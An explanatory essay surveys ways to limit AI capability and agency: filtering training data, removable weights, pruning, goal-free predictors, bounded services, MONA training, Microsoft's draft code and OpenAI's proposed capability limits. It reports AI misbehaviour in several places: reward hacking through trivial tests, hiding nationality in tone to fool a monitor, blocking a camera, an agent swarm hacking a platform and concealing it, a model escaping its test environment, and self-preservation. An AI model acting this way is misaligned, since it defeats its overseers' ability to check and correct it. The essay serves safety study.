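Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI includes one to train an AI only on science and engineering. Such an AI would learn little about people, but it might learn a lot of chemistry and biology, two subjects that later researchers have tried to remove from models.

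Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call an AI "artificially stupid" on a task if its designers deliberately restrict it to match a person's ability. They suggest capping an AI's processing speed and working memory at human levels, and they consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the AI could then store most of Wikipedia. They accept that slow hardware alone would not stop an AI from thinking better than people do.

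A cap on storage limits how much a model can learn but not which subjects it learns. Under this cap, a language model with 6.9 billion weights would count as unsafe whatever it had learned, because it takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest copying some human biases. According to the summary in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), the biases would limit the AI's intelligence and help it avoid behaviour that might harm people. This seems a poor choice for a human-AI team, because shared biases would increase the overlap between human and AI errors.

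### Filtering the training text

A more selective method is to remove dangerous subjects from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They worked with a harmless stand-in, facts related to biological threats that are not dangerous in themselves. Their filter has three steps:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
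2. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps those that contain fewer than two. About 92% of documents pass at this step.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted material. The program removes documents that score above a set threshold.

The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The stronger version of the filter leaves out the classifier and removes every document that the word search flags, which is 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weaker version uses the classifier only in a short final phase, where it removes 5.0% of documents instead of 9.4%.

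O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, and their unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so they made two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other scores each answer separately so that the model can't compare them.

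When models could not compare answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles how an already trained model processes dangerous topics. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

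The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject also stayed low through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run a hundred could run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The WMDP tests and data sets, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to create.

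Filtering removes stored facts but not the ability to use facts that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard to answer from memory but easy to answer with a certain passage. When the prompt included the passage, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the passage, so the two methods work better together, although no combination resisted every attack. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the passage can often read it without help. The ability to use supplied facts can also be useful in a model that stays on the developer's own computers, since the developer could give trusted users access to a restricted database.

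Adding false information was less successful. O'Brien and colleagues mixed inaccurate biology texts into the training data, and the models' scores on the dangerous subject often rose. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models focus more on biology, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the test.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge.

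### Removing words instead of documents

A model can learn from short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English documents that contained a few French phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens to try to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. Their program either skips the medical tokens when it adjusts the weights or replaces them with a blank.

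The largest models had 1.8 billion weights. At that size, a model trained with the medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

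Any filter makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering is effective against some abilities but can be expensive, miss harmful text and lower the quality of the data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The rest are harmless documents that the model could have learned from.

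Training can also actively suppress a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at medical text. A one-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did. The method also affected how well models predicted other text, and this effect depended on how strong the suppression was and was more favourable in larger models.

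Developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral sequences. Results from language models may not carry over to these models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text.

### Confining a skill to removable weights

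Filtering produces only one version of a model, but a vaccine laboratory may need knowledge that the public version should lack. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping such knowledge in a separate part of the network. The method restricts the updates from selected training examples to selected weights, which engineers can delete later.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved a small share of the weights for biology. The training program then treats each article according to its label:

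- A biology article adjusts only the reserved weights.
- For an article that is clearly about something else, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- An article with no label adjusts all the weights as usual.

After training, the engineers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

This method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology article mostly adjusts them. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge reaches the rest of the network in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. A fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a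 filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model, the same number as after strict filtering. After a standard unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, relearning took only 50 steps. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, two thirds of the amount in the original data. Training the model this way also slowed its learning of everything else, as much as losing about 5% of the computing power would.

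Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of their network has a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. The output of a layer is:

output = core(x) + m₁·E₁(x) + m₂·E₂(x) + m₃·E₃(x) + m₄·E₄(x)

Here x is the layer's input, each E is a module, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Four of these switches give 16 versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering requires a separate run for each version.

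Roland and colleagues measured how much of a skill remained by how much ordinary training it would take to reach the same level. When half the training text had no labels, their model with the modules off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. For filtering, the figure was 85%. Even 60% is far from complete ignorance, partly because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is general knowledge of language. The method worked with models of up to 5 billion weights, but Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

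A switch can also give false confidence. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which describes a similar design, warns that turning a module off proves only that the module did not run. The shared weights may already be able to do much the same thing as the module.

### Cutting a general model down

A narrow model trained only for its job would have no dangerous subjects to remove, but Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that a network sometimes needs broad training to learn a narrow skill. They trained networks to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions in a row of zeros and ones was odd or even. Four easy tasks used 4 positions each, and a hard task used all 16 of those positions. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task when training included the easy ones, compared with none of the 40 when they trained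 on the hard task alone.

Michaud and colleagues describe this task as contrived and note that a self-driving car does not have to learn from a broad collection of text. But where skills build on one another, engineers may have to train a general model first and then prune it.

Pruning works cleanly only if each skill has its own neurons. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, skills often shared neurons. After they removed as many neurons as they could without losing the skill they wanted, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill too. The amount of overlap varied with the network's random starting weights.

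They reduced the overlap by training the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty on the number of neurons in use:

total = prediction error + λ·Σ √(sum of the squared weights of each neuron)

The sum Σ runs over all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights of 3 and 4 add √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum if they belong to the same neuron, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to two different neurons. Training therefore concentrates the skill in a few neurons and shrinks the others, which the engineers can then remove. In the experiment reported in detail, the penalty allowed much heavier pruning and removed the unwanted skill robustly.

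They also compared ways of making narrow models for handwritten digits and for language. They tentatively found that pruning worked better than training a small model, either from scratch or to imitate a large one.

### A leading laboratory's attempt

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that it had experimented with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber abilities during training, ITPro reported. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes those abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, although the newer model was more capable overall. This would be consistent with a successful limit, but measuring the effect would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way.

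Anthropic took the milder step of not training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, which is stronger at them. All three were tested without safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stages reached, out of 16, in attacks on a browser component | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| Open-source programs in which it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
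| Working attacks on an old version of Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated attacks completed, from planning to execution | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at all four, which Anthropic attributes to general improvement. It nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is well behind at turning them into working attacks. The missing training may explain this gap, though Mythos 5 may have other advantages. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly protected networks. A strong general model can still acquire a skill when practice in it is withheld.

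Anthropic has also used a weaker model as a safety component. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 hands certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. The system routes these requests to the model that can do less harm instead of the one most likely to answer correctly. Some legitimate scientists and security workers will therefore get weaker help, which Anthropic accepted in order to be cautious at launch.

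### Why gaps refill

A model can often infer a withheld fact from the remaining data. Suppose that a hospital deletes smoking from its records, that 20% of patients smoke, and that each of two clues appears in 60% of smokers' records and 10% of other patients'. Finding one clue, without checking for the other, raises the chance that the patient smokes to 60%. If the clues are unrelated except through smoking, finding both raises it to 90%. A model trained on these records can therefore use the clues almost as it would have used the deleted field.

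Medical images contain clues that people can't see. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from scans alone, although doctors cannot. So deleting race from the written records would not keep it from a model that is also given the scans. Engineers also can't remove every clue from the scans if they don't know what the clues are.

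A capable model may also find another way to do what a limit was supposed to prevent. The programmer Simon Willison relays an example from the release of Opus 5. In one test, the model had to reconstruct a machine part from a drawing but had no way to view the drawing directly. It wrote an image-analysis program, extracted the shapes from the raw pixels and rebuilt the part. In Terziyan and Kaikova's terms, the model had a sensory disability and compensated for it with a skill it already had.

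How quickly a model regains missing knowledge probably depends on whether that knowledge is a fact or a skill. A measurement that appears in only a few papers is hard to derive from anything else, so removing those papers may work well. But finding a flaw in software mostly requires a good understanding of code, which developers want a model to have.

The effect of scale on filtering is still uncertain. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, since a larger share of what an unfiltered model learned about the subject was specific to that subject. But their largest models had 1.8 billion and 5 billion weights, and they mostly measured how well the models predicted text. The leading models are much more capable and may be able to work out the missing knowledge by reasoning.

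### Hazards the model can't warn about

Leaving knowledge out of a model can also be dangerous. Someone who asks for help cleaning a bathroom may mention bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner, which give off toxic gas when mixed. A model that has learned nothing about toxic gases might recommend using both.

Rathi and Radford measured this kind of loss by asking their models common health questions from the public and having another AI grade the answers. The models trained on token-filtered text gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and their answers were about a quarter as relevant and coherent. Medicine was a stand-in for more dangerous subjects, but the experiment shows how much ability to give ordinary help a model can lose when a broad subject is removed.

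A model can recognise a subject even if it has learned little about it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered text learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model. Such a model could be trained to defer these questions to a doctor. This would work for questions that are plainly about medicine, but not for the bathroom question, because a model that has never learned about the gas would not recognise the danger.

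In computer security, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 blocked many requests to find flaws, including some from programmers who wanted to fix their own code. For Opus 5, Anthropic began to allow searches for flaws in source code, which defenders use more, while still blocking them in finished programs. It could do this without retraining because the ability was still in the model. Removable modules would keep some of this flexibility.

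The main experiments on filtering, removable weights and pruning tested models by themselves, so they can't show whether people make safer decisions with a knowledge-limited model. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 tasks contain a hidden hazard and that a person working alone notices 12 of them. An unrestricted model that warns about 90% of the other 8 would leave about one unnoticed. A model without knowledge of the hazard would leave all 8 unnoticed, and if the person took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety and noticed two fewer hazards, 10 would go unnoticed.

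Researchers could test this with harmless tasks and three groups of people: one working alone, one with a filtered model and one with an unfiltered model of the same size. They would tell half of the people with the filtered model which subject it lacks. If that half notices more hazards than the other half, telling users about the gap may prevent some of the harm. Comparing people who use the filtered model with those working alone would show whether the model makes people less careful.

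## Restricting what a model may plan and do

A model can also know about a dangerous subject but lack the outputs it would need to act on it. Terziyan and Kaikova call such missing outputs functional disabilities. They are a weak safeguard for general models, because a person or another program can carry out almost any text a model writes. Researchers have therefore proposed limiting the goals a model pursues, the size of the tasks it takes on and how far ahead its training rewards it for planning.

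### Prediction without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without trying to cause them. It is meant as an alternative to agents, which plan and act on their own. The paper cites experiments in which agents deceived people or pursued aims nobody had given them, such as self-preservation.

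One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose the system has two theories of how a drug works, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the drug has a 90% chance of helping a patient under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. The system reports this number and leaves the decision about the drug to someone else.

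Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, including text by people who are lying, selling something or pursuing a goal. LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, wants to build AI around a predictor whose training data marks the status of each statement. If a company writes that its pill cures colds, for example, the data would record that the company wrote this, and the predictor would estimate separately whether the pill works. LawZero's announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) introduced a mathematical safety argument for this predictor. According to Bengio's summary, it could honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself.

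LawZero describes agency as depending partly on affordances (the actions open to a system) and partly on goal-directedness. Removing one of a model's outputs reduces its affordances, whereas Scientist AI is meant to lack goals. Building a system without goals is safer, if it works, because a system with goals might persuade a person to do what it can't do itself.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail. An agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the software would block the action if that chance was too high. This separation is attractive because the predictor would have no goal that depends on the agent's success.

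In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that developers can make an AI safe by making it honest, and that they can do much of this by changing its training objective. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the notes to that interview, mentions critics who doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also think it may arrive too late, because leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. A mathematical argument can't settle either objection. The proof concerns a predictor that approximates ideal reasoning, and a trained network may fall short of that in ways that are hard to notice, especially when it judges an action unlike any in its data.

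### Many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of very capable AI as a large collection of services, and questioned the assumption that it has to be a single agent. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Examples are a translation program and a program that designs a circuit board and then stops. An open-ended agent, by contrast, keeps working towards its goals for as long as it runs.

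A collection of AI services can be general without any single service being general, because some of the services develop new ones. If nobody has a program for predicting crop diseases, for example, the development services can build one. Drexler calls this idea Comprehensive AI Services, and he said in a talk at EA Global that "comprehensive" plays the same role in that name as "general" does in artificial general intelligence.

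Each service in this design has a narrow, stated job, so its user can test it on that job and knows what falls outside it. An engineer can replace one service without changing the others. But in the talk Drexler also called agents useful products of the technology, so his design limits the individual services, not what people build from them.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A third way to limit a model is to change how it learns to plan, while still letting it act over many steps. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. If the reward doesn't quite match what the designer wants, the model may learn to collect it in an unintended way, which researchers call reward hacking. The harder cases take several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

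Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method meant to prevent these multi-step cases even when the overseer can't recognise them. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the expected value of:

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

Here s is the situation at each step, a the action and r the reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later terms and instead maximises, at each step:

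rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. The agent still learns to take actions with future benefits, but only if the overseer judges them worthwhile beforehand.

In a made-up example, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both get a reward of 0.9 for being correct. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, for a further reward of 0.6 or 1.0. With γ at 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests (1.9) over thorough ones (1.5). MONA scores the tests only on their own reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests. If the overseer adds 0.3 for tests that cover the problem well, MONA favours thorough tests.

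One of the three experiments used almost this set-up. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote up to ten tests for each programming problem. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA prevented this cheating, and although the measured reward was lower, the code did better on a separate set of good tests. The pattern appeared over ten runs of each method.

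In the loan experiment, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without knowing nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing because the model had learned to hide the information in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed and stayed close to the best possible without using nationality.

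The last experiment took place on a small grid. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, push both boxes into the hole and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent delivered one box, as intended.

The researchers also varied how accurate the approval was in the grid. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead solved the task. As they added random error, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but if it planned too far ahead, it began to block the camera. Even with a lot of error, some intermediate planning range gave good performance without cheating.

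Under MONA, the overseer has to approve each step before seeing its outcome, because waiting to see what works restores the incentive that MONA removes. In a further test on loans, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of a model finish each task and used its result as the approval. The cheating came back because the model in training learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to take nationality into account.

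These experiments were small and designed so that cheating would be rewarded, and the language models had only two steps in which to cheat. In the programming test, the prompt described the model as a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers or flattering the overseer to win approval. It removes only the reward for long-range scheming, so a model that already has a goal from elsewhere in its training could still plan towards it.

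MONA probably reduces performance somewhat wherever the measured reward is accurate. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve that move in advance, so a model trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues regard MONA as preparation for much more capable systems. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead.

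### The limit on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-documented case of a limit on action that failed. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS was conventional software and learned nothing, but its history shows how a safety argument can stop matching the system it describes.

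Boeing's original safety assessment assumed that one activation could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) reports that the regulator's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they had not known.

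The limit also applied to each activation separately. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety assessment, pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but it activated again if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later. Two full activations with no correction between them could therefore move the tail by 5 degrees, more than eight times the original figure.

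In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crash. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false sensor reading. The two accidents killed 346 people. Poor maintenance, missing information for pilots and confusing alerts also contributed.

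Pilots were supposed to be the last protection. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), federal guidance assumed they would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020 corrected this. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. A limit protects people only if it holds for the whole system, including when actions repeat, inputs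 are faulty, or a person has to step in.

### When limited parts add up

The same problem arises with Drexler's services. Suppose a service may run for one hour and spend $100, but may also order work from other services with the same limits. If each service orders from two more, ten rounds involve 1,023 services, which can spend more than $100,000 in total while each stays within its limits. A service that can start a new copy of itself when its hour ends has no effective time limit.

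A guardrail that evaluates each action separately has a similar weakness. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. An agent that takes 1,000 actions just under that threshold, with independent risks, has about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. Actions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together, as when one program copies a customer list and another sends files to an outside address.

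Designers can set limits for the whole system, with one budget shared by all the services, one record of their actions and a check on the combined plan. This helps limit money and time, which are easy to add up. Limiting information or influence is harder because nobody can reliably measure how much of either a group of programs has gained.

A predictor without goals can also become part of an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to raise a company's profits, carry out the answer automatically and then ask again. The loop as a whole then pursues profit. *Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about tools that only propose plans. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of the available resources, and the tool is one of the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let the tool act as an agent. A designer can exclude such plans, but has to recognise them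 in all their forms.

### Approval by a person

Many designs make the model wait for a person's approval before it acts. This adds little protection if the person approves nearly everything. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 33 hours, so reviewers would have to hurry or approve in batches. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that even with enough time, reviewers may accept a bad recommendation because the model is usually right.

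The person may also have no independent way to judge a plan. Someone who reads a 40-step plan and the model's explanation of it is mostly checking whether the explanation makes sense, rather than whether the plan is safe.

Approval is more useful for a few consequential actions. If only 20 of the 2,000 actions are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each in a little over three hours. The software has to identify those 20 correctly, and it should block them until the reviewer approves instead of relying on the model to ask. MONA moves much of the overseer's work into training, where there is more time to judge each step, but it then relies on the model behaving the same way after deployment.

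### Why users and firms prefer agents

All these limits make a system slower or less useful for some jobs, so developers have a reason to loosen them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen uses "tool AI" for a system that only supplies information or predictions, while people approve and carry out every action. He argues that tools will lose out to agents because they will be less intelligent as well as less convenient.

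An agent is convenient because it can book a flight for the user as well as find one. In fields such as stock trading, waiting for a person can mean missing the opportunity.

A system that chooses its own actions can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to work on each part of a problem. These choices help it learn and solve problems, so removing them makes it less intelligent. For example, a tool that finds software faults might need to run a program, see where it fails and use the result to choose the next test. If a person has to approve each run, the tool gets fewer results to learn from.

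*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It argues that training models to be effective makes them more agentic whether or not developers intend it. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

Gwern's prediction about demand has mostly come true, since the leading models now work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a person a day. But some users, such as a doctor who wants a second opinion or a researcher comparing theories, may need only a good prediction, and the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' design works without goals. Much of an agent's ability also comes from learning to predict text before any training to act. A predictor could therefore remain valuable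 even if an agent built on it were more capable.

This reply is weaker where firms compete on the same task. If one company's agent can do in an hour what another company's limited tool and its user do in a day, the second company is under pressure to remove the limit. Boeing raised the limit on MCAS because it wanted the software to do more, and AI developers will have similar reasons to loosen their limits. Voluntary restraint is easier to keep up if competitors accept the same restraint or a law requires it.

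### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is meaningful human control. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the main requirements are that models respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and stay within the scope they have been given. The code takes precedence over the policies of the business using the model, which take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can override the rules on human control.

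Microsoft's AI rulebook requires a model to fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The model also may not expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from reviewers. Microsoft presents these rules as accepting a narrower system in return for control.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited an incident in July 2026 as a reason for urgency. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. Microsoft's draft is easier to apply to single models than to swarms. In its public consultation, Microsoft asked, among other questions, how the framework should address systems of many agents.

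Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results to judge. Training a model to follow the code is also different from removing one of its outputs. A model without access to email can't send an email, but a model trained not to send one still can, and might if the training fails in an unfamiliar situation. Permissions enforced by other software would provide a second safeguard.

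### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting AI capability itself. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They want AI developers to agree to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they suggest focusing on whether people can still monitor the models.

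Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its competitors were following similar standards.

They prefer to use perplexity as the measure, alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it earlier in November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

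Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures, released Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. His main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The Chinese site IT之家 gives the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

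| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The problem resembles the one with MCAS because the limit would cover one stage of training, while the whole system's ability depended on a later stage. The table also supports part of Gwern's argument, since training by trial and reward added more capability than better prediction did.

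The measure is still informative about pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but has improved a great deal since. A limit based on loss might therefore restrict models now, even though it would have missed most of the progress between those two. He also points out that the figures depend on the data and on how text is divided into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare.

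Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a cap on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can teach a model to cheat. IT之家 reports that among four recent Anthropic models, automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This would suggest that limiting pretraining could make models behave worse, but Kaplan cautions that the models have also become better at recognising tests.

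He would instead combine measures such as testing general capability after all training is complete, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. He also proposes auditors based inside the companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. He accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, but expects that more capable independent monitors can still help catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test.

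Some of the disagreement is about who should enforce a limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a proposal for a law on the same day. Neither his plan nor OpenAI's would halt development. Under Amodei's, public agencies or licensed outside testers could block the training or release of a model, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among developers and gives governments no specific role.
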